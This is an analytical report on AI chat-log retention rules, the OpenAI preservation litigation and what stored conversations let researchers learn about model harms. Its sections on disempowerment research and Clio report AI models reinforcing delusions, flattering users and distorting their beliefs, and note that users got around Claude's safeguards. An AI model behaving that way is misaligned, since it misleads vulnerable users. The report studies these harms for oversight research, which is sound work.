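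Neither Wang's order nor the October agreement contains this restriction. It probably came from OpenAI's own privacy commitments or its reading of privacy law, and there are good reasons for it. Users had tried to get rid of these chats, and OpenAI had told the public that it was keeping them against its will. If it had then given its researchers access to them, users would have had reason to doubt both the deletion button and the sincerity of the company's objections in court.

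The restriction also limited safety research less than it might seem, because it did not apply to ordinary saved histories. Safety staff could still study those as far as OpenAI's normal rules allowed, but not the API traffic or the chats that users had chosen not to keep. A lawsuit over a user's death could legally require OpenAI to search the archive for that person's conversations, but this would not allow a general study of how the model had behaved.

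### The sample of 20 million

While the order was in force, the two sides were also negotiating over a sample of saved conversations. The sample hardly overlaps with the archive preserved under the order, though press coverage often confused the two disputes. It contains 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), so it ends months before the archive begins. It also leaves out temporary and deleted chats, as the law firm Anderson Kill points out.

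The news organisations had asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI proposed 20 million, citing cost among its reasons, and the news organisations accepted this as a first step. OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample and offered instead to search it and produce the relevant conversations. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that private conversations "should not become collateral in a dispute over online content access" (Soni and Coyer, 2025, *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*). A Times spokesperson replied that no user's privacy was at risk, because the court had ordered anonymised samples under a protective order.

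Wang sided with the news organisations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026 and found that she had given enough weight to privacy. He reasoned in part that users had voluntarily given these conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. That reasoning fits a saved chat much better than a deleted one, so his ruling doesn't settle whether anyone outside OpenAI should see the archive.

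OpenAI had already delivered a version of the sample in December, with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". A less heavily redacted version followed on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The news organisations complained that it still hid many mentions of their own names and websites, which they needed to search for. Safety investigators could have similar trouble, because a tool that removes every name and place might also remove the name a deluded user had given to the chatbot, or the clinic that a model had invented.

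OpenAI had also copied older conversations for its own tests. In March 2026, Wang ordered it to hand over 88 million of these copies, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The news organisations say OpenAI had collected 78 million of them by June 2023 and removed personal information from them, as part of an internal programme called Project Giraffe. Test sets like this can outlast the logs they were made from, but they don't cover features added later. The news organisations found that these conversations contained no data on how ChatGPT fetches articles from the web to answer a question, which had become one of their main concerns.

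### The accusations of July 2026

On 9 July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI for destroying and hiding evidence. They allege that it kept deleting conversations after Wang's order, including more than a million of the 20 million in the agreed sample. OpenAI replaced these with other conversations, and replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The news organisations want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that the company deleted billions of logs.

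The news organisations also claim that OpenAI considered complying with the order, decided it would be hard, and took no steps to do so. The testimony behind this claim is blacked out. The claim is hard to reconcile with the October agreement, which the news organisations negotiated and which refers to separate data tables that OpenAI "created in response to the Preservation Order". OpenAI may have saved new conversations in those tables but kept deleting older ones, such as a chat from 2023 that its user removed in July 2025. On a natural reading, the order covered those too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson called the accusations "blatantly false" and accused the New York Times of trying to invade the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the case.

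One of the accusations concerns whether the court needed such a broad order. In January 2025, OpenAI told the court that it had no existing way to preserve only the conversations that mentioned the news organisations' content. The news organisations now say that Project Giraffe's tools could search large sets of conversations for those mentions. If so, OpenAI could have searched each month's logs before deleting them and kept only the matches, and nearly everyone else's deleted chats would have disappeared on schedule. But this would have worked only because the news organisations already had the articles they were looking for.

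## Consumer terms of 2025: longer storage for users who allow training

In August 2025, while a court order required OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted, Anthropic asked its users to agree to longer storage. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (28 August 2025) set out a five-year retention period for the conversations of users who allowed Anthropic to train models on them. For users who refused, Anthropic would keep its existing 30-day period, which was already shorter than the 90 days in its 2024 schedule.

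*Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) compared versions of the privacy policy and found that Anthropic had previously trained on consumer chats only if users opted in. Under the new terms, it would train on them unless users opted out. Anthropic expected the data to improve its models' skills and its detection of scams and abuse. According to heise's *Opt-out required*, Anthropic justified the five-year retention period by how long models take to develop, saying that those released in 2025 had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier. It also said that consistent data over longer periods should make the models' behaviour more stable.

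The new terms covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool) when used through those accounts. They did not cover businesses, schools, governments or API customers. The conversations kept for five years therefore contain almost no evidence of how Claude behaves in a bank or hospital, except where staff used personal accounts.

The longer period applied only to new or resumed chats, so a chat that its user abandoned in July 2025 was not kept any longer. If someone returned to an old chat, Anthropic could presumably keep the earlier messages too, as part of the same conversation. The rule would therefore be more likely to preserve conversations that run for months, in which a model has the most time to reinforce a delusion.

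If a user deletes a chat, Anthropic will not use it in future training, but it can't remove the chat from models it has already trained. Anthropic keeps feedback data for five years whatever the user chose about training, so someone who refuses training can still leave a record by pressing the thumbs-down button. Researchers later used feedback data to study Claude's behaviour.

According to the current version of Anthropic's announcement, existing users had until 8 October to decide, and after that they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Early reports gave the deadline as 28 September, which is also the effective date in an archived copy of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Anthropic evidently extended the deadline and edited the announcement without changing the August date on it.

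Data stored from those six weeks could mislead anyone who studies it. The terms took effect for each user on acceptance, so the early September conversations kept for the longer period came only from people who had accepted early. If some harm seems to become more common between September and October, the cause may be the addition of users who accepted later rather than a change in Claude.

### The consent window

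Existing users saw the choice in a pop-up window with a large black "Accept" button. According to *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*, the training permission was in smaller print below, next to a switch that Anthropic had preset to "On". A user who clicked "Accept" without changing the switch agreed to training and five-year storage. *Anthropic users face a new choice* argues that this design practically guarantees that many users won't notice what they have agreed to.

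The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* also criticises the faint "Not now" button. A dark pattern is an interface that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. The article argues that this one clearly fails the standards of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which does not count a pre-ticked box as consent.

That objection is decisive only if Anthropic relies on consent as its legal basis for training. The GDPR also lets companies process personal data for a "legitimate interest", a term Wheeler found in Anthropic's updated policy. If that is the basis, the preset switch is still manipulative, but the rule on pre-ticked boxes does not determine whether the training is lawful. Anthropic did at least ask its existing users and require an answer. The Decoder points out that OpenAI had trained on ChatGPT conversations by default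 from the start.

The preset also affects what investigators can learn. Because Anthropic preset the switch to "On", the five-year store includes conversations from users who clicked without reading as well as from those who chose to take part. An "Off" preset would have captured only the second group, which is probably much smaller and less typical. The "On" preset is therefore worse for consent but probably produces better evidence, though the store still lacks conversations from users who read the terms and objected.

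### Two versions of Anthropic's help page

Anthropic's help page on consumer retention changed between October 2025 and July 2026. In the October version, Anthropic promised that if users refused training, their chats "will be retained in our back-end storage systems for up to 30 days". This probably referred to separate back-end copies, because Anthropic also told users on the same page that they controlled their chat history and could delete conversations at any time. If the limit had applied to every copy on Anthropic's servers, users could not have reopened a chat after a month, even if they had never deleted it.

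By July 2026, Anthropic had dropped that sentence. The remaining rule lets all users delete a chat whenever they like, after which Anthropic removes it from its back-end systems within 30 days. Under this wording, the 30-day limit applies only to how long deletion takes, so an undeleted chat from someone who refused training can stay in their history for years, still linked to their account. Anthropic may not have changed its practice, since its 2024 terms already left saved chats under users' control.

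The wording for users who allow training changed too. In October 2025, Anthropic wrote that it "will retain your data for up to 5 years", without mentioning de-identification, which on its face allowed it to keep conversations with names attached for that long. In July 2026, it wrote that it "may" keep the data "in a de-identified format" in its "model training pipelines". An investigator can no longer assume that a long-term copy exists or that it can be traced to an account.

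Suppose someone discovers in 2028 that Claude gave dangerous advice about drug doses in spring 2026. Investigators could use the training copies to see how often this happened and what Claude wrote, but not to identify the users to warn. For that, they would have to find the same text in the saved chat histories, which are still linked to accounts. This would work only if the user had not deleted the chat and Anthropic's rules allowed the search. Anthropic also uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, which could remove the medical details that made the advice dangerous.

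It is also unclear whether the de-identified copies can still be linked to their users. Anthropic promises not to train future models on a chat that a user deletes. It could keep that promise by leaving an identifier on the training copy so that it can find the copy later, or by building each new training set from the chats that users have not deleted. If an identifier remains, an investigator or someone with a subpoena might be able to trace a harm to an account.

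The July version also allows Anthropic to keep chats longer "to resolve disputes", a reason the October version of that paragraph did not include. If a user complains that Claude harmed them, the company could presumably rely on this to save the conversation before anyone goes to court.

### What other companies keep

Anthropic was unusual in waiting until 2025 to train on consumer chats by default. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues examined the May 2025 privacy policies of six American developers and concluded that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. The six include Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with Wheeler's finding unless the researchers were counting its use of flagged or rated conversations. They also found that some developers kept chats indefinitely.

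The terms of the main chatbots differ most in what happens when a user refuses training. The Google entries below come from Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the ChatGPT entries from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and the Grok entries from the consumer FAQ that xAI (2025) published in May. Meta explains deletion for Meta AI on a help page. Briceño (2025), who checked claims about AI training for PolitiFact, found that American users could not opt out.

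| Company | Default storage | Effect of opting out of training | After the user deletes a chat | Flagged or reviewed chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Until the user deletes the chat, plus a training copy for up to 5 years | No new training copies | Removed from back-end storage within 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
| Google (Gemini) | 18 months, adjustable to 3 months, 36 months or no limit | New chats last 72 hours | Chats that people have reviewed remain | Up to 3 years for reviewed chats |
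| Meta (Meta AI) | No general period stated | No opt-out for US users | Disappears from the user's view, with no stated back-end deadline | No period stated |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Until the user deletes the chat | No stated effect on saved chats | Removed within 30 days, with exceptions | Longer if security or the law requires it |
| xAI (Grok) | Until the user deletes the chat | No stated effect on saved chats | Removed within 30 days, with exceptions | Longer for safety, security or legal reasons |

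Google links training and storage most closely, controlling both with one setting, Keep Activity. When it is on, Google saves chats for 18 months by default and can train on them. When it is off, Google doesn't train on new chats and keeps them with the account for 72 hours to respond to the user, process feedback and protect against misuse or system failure. If Gemini harmed someone who had switched the setting off and nobody noticed for four days, the conversation would ordinarily be gone.

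ChatGPT or Grok users can refuse training and still have years of saved chats linked to their accounts. An investigator at OpenAI or xAI therefore loses far fewer chats when users refuse training than one at Google. Deleted and private chats leave larger gaps in the records. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and xAI deletes private chats within 30 days.

Google's retention periods for Gemini chats barely changed in 2025. In March, Google already kept chats for 72 hours when users turned off the Gemini Apps Activity setting, and kept reviewed chats for up to three years (Google, 2025). By September, it had renamed the setting Keep Activity (Google, 2025).

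Google's reviewed chats could be unusually good evidence. Reviewers assess whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, so they can catch model failures even when the user broke no rule. Google then keeps the chat for up to three years, even if the user deletes their own copy. However, Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. It also does not publish how it selects chats for review, so outsiders cannot use them to calculate how common a harm is. Even when Keep Activity is off, a user who sends feedback also gives Google their last 24 hours of chats, which can add to this material.

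OpenAI and xAI both exempt conversations from deletion if they have already de-identified them and separated them from the account. A user who deletes a conversation may therefore remove the only named copy and leave an anonymous one behind. xAI also exempts pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name. Whoever holds the key to the code might still be able to link the data to the user.

xAI's later privacy policy, which ConductAtlas quotes, allows it to keep deleted conversations for "legal, compliance, or safety purposes". OpenAI's exceptions have differed by plan. In its 2025 response to the preservation order, OpenAI reserved the right to keep deleted chats from its individual plans for legal or security reasons, but for its Team plan it mentioned only legal requirements.

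Meta's main change in 2025 was to how it used conversations rather than how it stored them. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they saw. More than a billion people used Meta AI each month. Someone who chatted about hiking might see advertisements for boots, but Meta promised not to use conversations about health, religion or politics for advertising. MacRumors (2025) reported that people could opt out only by not using the AI, and that the change did not apply in some places, including the EU and the UK.

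This gives Meta a commercial reason to store what it learns from chats, but an investigator could not learn what Meta AI had answered from a stored advertising interest in hiking. Meta also reserves the right to use these conversations for safety. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that the purposes in Facebook's revised policy include safety and sharing information with law enforcement. Meta (2025) says it stores transcripts of voice conversations on its Quest headsets for up to a year unless the user deletes them. Without a similar figure for ordinary chats, outsiders can't work out how far back an investigation of Meta AI could reach.

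Companies have sometimes kept more data from agents than from chatbots. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser for the user. OpenAI kept Operator's chats, browsing history and screenshots for up to 90 days after a user deleted them, compared with 30 days for ChatGPT, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI’s Operator saves deleted data months longer than ChatGPT* (2025). *OpenAI’s Operator May Store Deleted Data for Up to 90 Days* reports that OpenAI said it needed the longer period to combat misuse. If Operator had bought something from a fraudulent website and the user had deleted the session, investigators could still have seen the page 60 days later. OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT retention lists no separate period for agents. Google's Gemini Agent works only while Keep Activity is on, so nobody can use it under the 72-hour rule.

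### Who is missing from the surviving data

When storage depends on the training choice, old data can misstate how common a harm was, just as saved chats can when users are more likely to delete the harmful ones. Suppose that 60% of conversations come from users who allow training, and that 1 in 1,000 of these is harmful. Among the other 40%, the rate is 2 in 1,000. The true rate per 1,000 is:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4

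Of a million conversations, 1,400 were harmful, and 800 of those came from users who did not allow training. If only the conversations of users who allowed training survive, the investigator will find a rate of 1.0 harmful conversations per 1,000, about 29% below the true rate of 1.4.

The size of the error depends on how the two groups differ. Let a be the share of conversations from users who allow training, and let k be the harm rate among the rest divided by the rate among those who allow it. Then:

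surviving rate / true rate = 1 / (a + (1 − a) × k)

If 60% of conversations come from users who allow training, and harmful conversations are five times as common among other users, the surviving data shows only 38% of the true rate of harm. If harmful conversations are half as common among other users, the data shows 125% of the true rate, making the model look more harmful than it was.

k could plausibly be above or below 1. Stanford University's (2025) summary of work by King and colleagues advised people to think twice about what they share with chatbots and to opt out of training whenever possible. If people who discuss an illness or suicidal thoughts are the most likely to follow this advice, their conversations will be the first to disappear from old data. But the people who find the setting might instead be cautious, technically skilled users who mostly ask for help with code. Incognito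 chats add to the problem at Anthropic because it never uses them for training, even when the user has allowed training.

An investigator who acts quickly can correct for some of this. If the harm is still going on, text from both groups should exist for at least the last few weeks. The investigator can estimate k by comparing the two groups' rates over that period, then use it to adjust the older figures. In the example, a recent sample would show that users who refuse training have twice the harm rate of those who allow it, so the investigator would multiply the older rate of 1.0 by 1.4. This assumes that k stayed the same over time. If the harm ended before the recent data begins, the investigator can't estimate k this way.

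Under Anthropic's July 2026 wording, undeleted chats from users who refused training may still be in those users' histories. Researchers might not be able to use them, though, since privacy controls kept Anthropic's own engineers from reading the exchanges they needed in 2025. If researchers are allowed to study only the training copies, the bias is the same as if the other chats had been deleted.

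Investigators can answer some questions without a representative sample. For example, if the same kinds of people keep allowing training, a sudden rise in harmful answers in their conversations can show which model release caused the problem.

### The privacy cost of five years

For a user who chats every day, a breach or subpoena could eventually expose about 61 times as many days of conversation under five-year retention as under a strict 30-day limit. A year after the user accepts the new terms, stored conversations would go back only about 12 times as far as under the 30-day limit, and they will not cover the full five years before late August 2030.

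How much the risk increases depends on whether the user deletes chats. People who never delete them already have a long history on Anthropic's servers, linked to their account, so the training copy mainly adds a second place someone could steal it from. The training copy could add much more risk for people who delete chats regularly, if it survives the deletion.

De-identification protects against some demands better than others. If a divorce lawyer subpoenas one person's conversations, a company may be unable to find them if they are stored without account links. But the news organisations suing OpenAI wanted a sample of 20 million conversations and did not need to know whose they were. A thief who obtained de-identified text could still recognise people from what they wrote. As King and colleagues point out, conversations can reveal far more context about a person than a form or a search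 query. Someone who asks for help with a letter to their landlord may include both names and the address.

Most safety investigations probably don't need five years of stored conversations. In the earlier example of a 120-day fault that ended 40 days before anyone noticed, a 180-day retention period already saved everything the provider had stored from the fault. A five-year period would save no more of those records and would expose about ten times as many days of conversations. The extra years help only with harms that take longer to discover. Anthropic chose five years with model development in mind, and even that argument is based on development cycles of two years or less.

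For this fault, investigators would do better with 180 days of everyone's conversations than with five years from the 60% who allowed training. They could read all of the affected text, and the training choice would not bias their estimates. But the company would have to keep the conversations of people who had refused, for six times as long as it promised them in 2025.

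## Studying past model behaviour with the records that survive, 2025 to 2026

When Claude's answers got worse in August 2025, Anthropic still had most of the affected conversations, but its engineers often could not read them. In its postmortem, Anthropic traced the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the model, which overlapped in time and affected different versions of Claude.

| Bug | Began | Models affected | Fixed or reversed | Published share of requests |
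|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed from 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray characters appeared in answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September | None |
| The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | None |

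The routing bug sent some ordinary requests to servers meant for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made this much more common. Once a conversation reached the wrong server, its later messages usually went there too, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one misrouted message, although no more than 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted in any hour.

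Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared. With a 30-day retention period, even the earliest affected requests should still have been in its logs, apart from those of ZDR customers and of people who used Claude through Amazon or Google. Those logs would have begun to expire around 4 September, the day Anthropic started deploying its fix for the routing bug. The main obstacle was the privacy controls described earlier, which kept engineers from opening the conversations they needed and would have done the same for any logs kept longer.

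Anthropic published shares of affected requests only for the routing bug. It could probably count those requests from server records, which show where each request went regardless of its content. The effects of the other two bugs appeared in the answers. One put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions, which a simple automated search could have found without anyone reading the conversations. Anthropic has since added a test for such characters to its deployment process.

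The third bug was harder to recognise, because a badly chosen word looks like an ordinary mistake. The same prompt could also work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3 because of users' reports. The company could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. An engineer with full access to the conversations might still have struggled to diagnose it, since the text of a bad answer doesn't show what else the hardware was doing at the time.

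Anthropic considered its tests the more basic failure. The tests missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's traffic change. The company promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on live systems, and better tools for debugging users' reports without weakening their privacy. It also asked users to keep pressing the thumbs-down button and sending bug reports, but did not promise engineers wider access to conversations.

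### Letting a model do the reading

Anthropic already had a tool for studying conversations that its staff are not allowed to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Claude reads the conversations and researchers see only group-level results. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. The postmortem does not mention whether the engineers tried it.

A researcher writes questions, which Anthropic calls facets, such as "What task is the user working on?" Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers every question, leaving out names and other private details. If the answers are numbers or multiple choice, the software counts them. If they are free text, it converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and groups answers with similar numbers. Claude looks at examples from each group and writes a title and a short description.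 The software drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information. The researcher sees the descriptions and the counts.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It sorted 94% of them into the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second artificial set, about harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. They also ran the tool on 5,000 real conversations to measure how much private information remained at each stage. About 10% of the conversations contained some, as did about 1.5% of Claude's summaries and none of the final group descriptions.

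The minimum group size protects individuals but also hides rare harms. Willison's notes on an interview with the tool's developers record a goal of at least 1,000 users per group. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of how to extract private information from the tool's results, gives a minimum of 50 chats as an example. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, each from a different user, a minimum of 1,000 would hide any pattern rarer than 1 in 250, and a minimum of 50 would hide any rarer than 1 in 5,000. Tamkin and colleagues accept that the tool is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour never happened.

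For safety work, Anthropic uses a version of Clio without these minimums. Its results can be traced to individual accounts, and only a small number of authorised staff may see them, as Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms. In one case, this version found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they exposed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements from this analysis, so a similar operation run through one of them would not have shown up.

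The same work produced a rare measurement of how much Anthropic's classifiers miss on subjects they were supposed to cover. They flagged 31% of conversations in a group that the tool had titled as unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes, and 60% in a group where users wanted a novel with extreme sexual and violent content. If Anthropic had kept only flagged conversations, an investigator a year later would have found less than a third of the first group. Not every conversation in that group necessarily broke the rules, and Anthropic has probably improved its classifiers since 2024.

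### A year of change in rated conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used the tool to look for "disempowerment potential", meaning conversations in which Claude might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Claude might distort a user's beliefs by confirming that the government is plotting against them. It might distort their values if they let it decide whether their partner is a bad person, and their actions if they ask it to write every message to that partner and send the messages unchanged. The researchers say "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. When it did, for example because a user came back and regretted sending a message, they counted the distortion as having happened.

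Their main sample was 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed plainly irrelevant ones, such as requests to debug code. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest on a scale from none to severe. Severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations.

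These figures are approximate, and Sharma and colleagues present them as a broad picture without claiming precision. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's grades were within one level of a human's, but many could still have been one level too high or too low. The first filter also discarded a little over 10% of the conversations it should have kept.

To see whether the problem was growing, the researchers needed conversations older than their one-week December sample. Anthropic kept standard Claude.ai data for only a limited period, so they used feedback data, which it keeps for longer. They drew about 42,857 rated conversations for each month from October 2024 to October 2025 and 6,475 from part of November, 563,612 in total, and graded them with the same prompts as the December sample.

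Opus 4.5 was not released until November 2025, and the researchers wrote their definitions of disempowerment after most of the conversations had ended. They could apply the model and the definitions to conversations from October 2024 only because Anthropic still had the text.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most steeply after May 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs became more common from June, reached about 1% in August, and then partly declined. The researchers also tracked signs that users were vulnerable, for example because of acute distress or a major upheaval in their lives. Moderate vulnerability increased the most of the risk factors they measured, reaching about 4% of rated conversations by November.

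### Who presses the button

People choose which conversations to rate, and they may mostly rate those with unusually good or bad answers. Sharma and colleagues therefore warn against comparing how often something appears in feedback data with how often it appears in ordinary traffic. Signs of an adopted false belief appeared in about 1% of rated conversations in August 2025 but in 0.048% of ordinary ones that December, roughly a twentieth as often. Some of that difference could reflect a real improvement over the four months, but nobody can tell how much because no ordinary sample from August was available.

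A trend within the feedback data is safer to rely on, provided that the same sorts of people keep rating the same sorts of conversations, but they may not have. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in one month, of which 20 (2%) are disempowering and 400 are complaints about broken code. A better model then comes out, and the complaints about code fall to 100. If nothing else changes, there are now 700 ratings, and the 20 disempowering conversations make up 2.9% of them. The disempowering share has risen by more than 40%, although users have had as many disempowering conversations as before.

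Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility, and software development did make up a shrinking share of the ratings. They tested it by looking separately at the subjects with the highest rates of disempowerment potential, which include mental health and personal relationships. These subjects became more common in the feedback data, but the rates within them also rose, so a change of subject can't explain the whole increase. The people rating conversations about relationships in late 2025 may still have differed from those rating them a year earlier.

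The data also doesn't show why vulnerability rose. The researchers doubt that people's lives became so much harder in a single year. Users may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles, or more vulnerable users may have started to leave ratings.

Just under 80% of rated conversations got a thumbs-up, and the share was higher for those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. If Anthropic had kept only the conversations that users complained about, it would have lost about four in five of the ones this study was looking for. A company that treats feedback mainly as a list of complaints could easily make that mistake. Users who had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it gave far fewer thumbs-up than average, so complaints would be a better place to look for that harm.

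The researchers can't tell from these ratings whether disempowering conversations are more likely than others to be rated. For that, they would also need to know how many such conversations went unrated in the same month. They had ordinary conversations to count in December 2025, but for most of the preceding year they had only rated ones.

### What the trend can establish about a model

Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any model version, even though Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025, just before the steepest part of the rise. They point out that the increase built up over several months, whereas a fault in a new model should have caused a sudden jump when people started using it.

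That argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because if a model encouraged people to rely on it a little more each week, its effects would also build up gradually. The researchers allow for something like this when they suggest that a release might change who uses Claude, how they use it, and who leaves feedback. The gradual rise is evidence that the new models weren't the only cause, but they may still have contributed.

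The study supports the claim that rated conversations contained more disempowerment potential in late 2025 than in late 2024. It can't show that Sonnet 4 was more disempowering than the model before it, or that the two were equally safe.

A fairer test would compare two versions that people were using in the same weeks, preferably with users assigned to them at random. If that opportunity has passed, researchers could take stored conversations from before the release, have both the old and the new model write the next reply, and grade the replies. Any difference would then come from the models, since the users and their messages would be the same. Even rated conversations would be enough. But this test covers only one reply at a time, and many of the false beliefs in the study grew over dozens of exchanges. It also requires the company to keep the old model usable, as well as the conversations.

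### How many conversations are enough

Suppose that a harm occurs in a share p of conversations and that an investigator draws n of them at random. The chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For that chance to reach 95%, the investigator needs:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

To be reasonably sure of seeing a harm that occurs in 1 conversation in 1,000, an investigator needs to read about 3,000 conversations. If the investigator reads that many and finds nothing, the harm is probably rarer than 1 in 1,000, but it may well exist. On Google's cloud, the routing bug of August 2025 affected fewer than 1 request in 250,000, so an investigator would have needed at least 750,000 requests to be reasonably sure of seeing it once.

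Finding one case also takes far fewer conversations than measuring how common the harm is. To estimate a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within a tenth of its value, an investigator needs around 384 cases, and so about 384,000 conversations. Detecting a change takes fewer conversations than that, but more than finding one case. If the rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 1,000 between two months, a sample of about 23,500 conversations from each month gives an 80% chance of detecting the increase. All these figures assume that the people or software reviewing the conversations make no mistakes.

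Sharma and colleagues had over 42,000 rated conversations for nearly every month, which is plenty by this standard. Having more would not have helped, because they would still have come only from people who choose to rate conversations. The researchers would have learned more about ordinary users from a random sample of 23,500 conversations from each of the fourteen months, about 330,000 in all, than from the 563,612 rated ones they had. That would be a very small sample for a service that receives millions of messages a day, but it would mean keeping some users' private conversations for over a year when those users had done nothing to invite it.

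### Outside researchers and Claude's data

Anthropic's staff designed and ran most of this work. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (MIT Technology Review), Guo reports that researchers complain that AI companies release only the usage data they want people to see. Anka Reuel of Stanford told her that there is no independent source to confirm the data.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that let three outside groups investigate their own questions using Claude's conversations. The groups were a Stanford language technology laboratory, an Oxford laboratory that studies how people process information, and METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations that took place in April and May 2026. Anthropic's contracts allowed it to review the work for privacy,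 confidential information, accuracy and material that could help people misuse Claude, but not to block embarrassing findings.

According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the research groups never saw the conversations in Anthropic's data. They first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic then ran the questions on its own data, and its staff checked every description of a group of conversations before sharing it. In each study, staff altered or removed descriptions covering 3% to 4.3% of the conversations, including those that explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

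Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code. All the conversations came from the Free, Pro and Max plans, so none of the three could study Team, Enterprise or API customers. The Claude Code sessions came only from people who had allowed their data to be used for training, which adds the bias described in the previous section.

The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves. The gaps in the records are more worrying given the Stanford finding, because a mistake in a legal letter, for example, may take months to come to light.

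Anthropic chose the sampling window for METR's study to include the release of a new Claude model, so METR could compare sessions from just before and just after the release, which the feedback data did not allow. For each period, METR compared how long tasks took with Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. Early results suggest that newer models save more time. A comparison over a few weeks is better evidence about a particular model than a trend over fourteen months, because much less else can change in that time. But people may still keep their hardest tasks for a new model, and METR's analysis is unfinished.

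### Checking answers without the text

If Claude misunderstands a question, the researchers get a neat but wrong set of categories, and nobody can check it against the conversations. Anthropic withdrew all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions. Some questions that worked well on WildChat failed on Claude's data, which contains less casual and creative writing.

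Questions about harm are especially risky. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in every one, even where it behaved well. The group descriptions then tend to make minor faults sound worse, so ordinary agreement with a user can be described as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic advises researchers to offer Claude an answer such as "nothing notable", and to use fixed categories rather than free-text groups when they want to know how common something is. It also warns that the 2024 accuracy figures are for conversation topics. Nobody validated the tool in that work for judging how Claude behaved or how users felt, which safety investigators would usually want to know.

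Sharma and colleagues avoided the worst of this, because they used fixed grades with a "none" option and compared them with human judgments. Another solution is to check the answers against a different record. In a separate study of Claude Code, Anthropic compared its classifier's labels with telemetry, the technical data that the program records about its own use. The telemetry showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the classifier had labelled as creating or changing code. Telemetry can survive when the conversation doesn't, but it can confirm only the kinds of event it records, and it would not show whether Claude had flattered the programmer.

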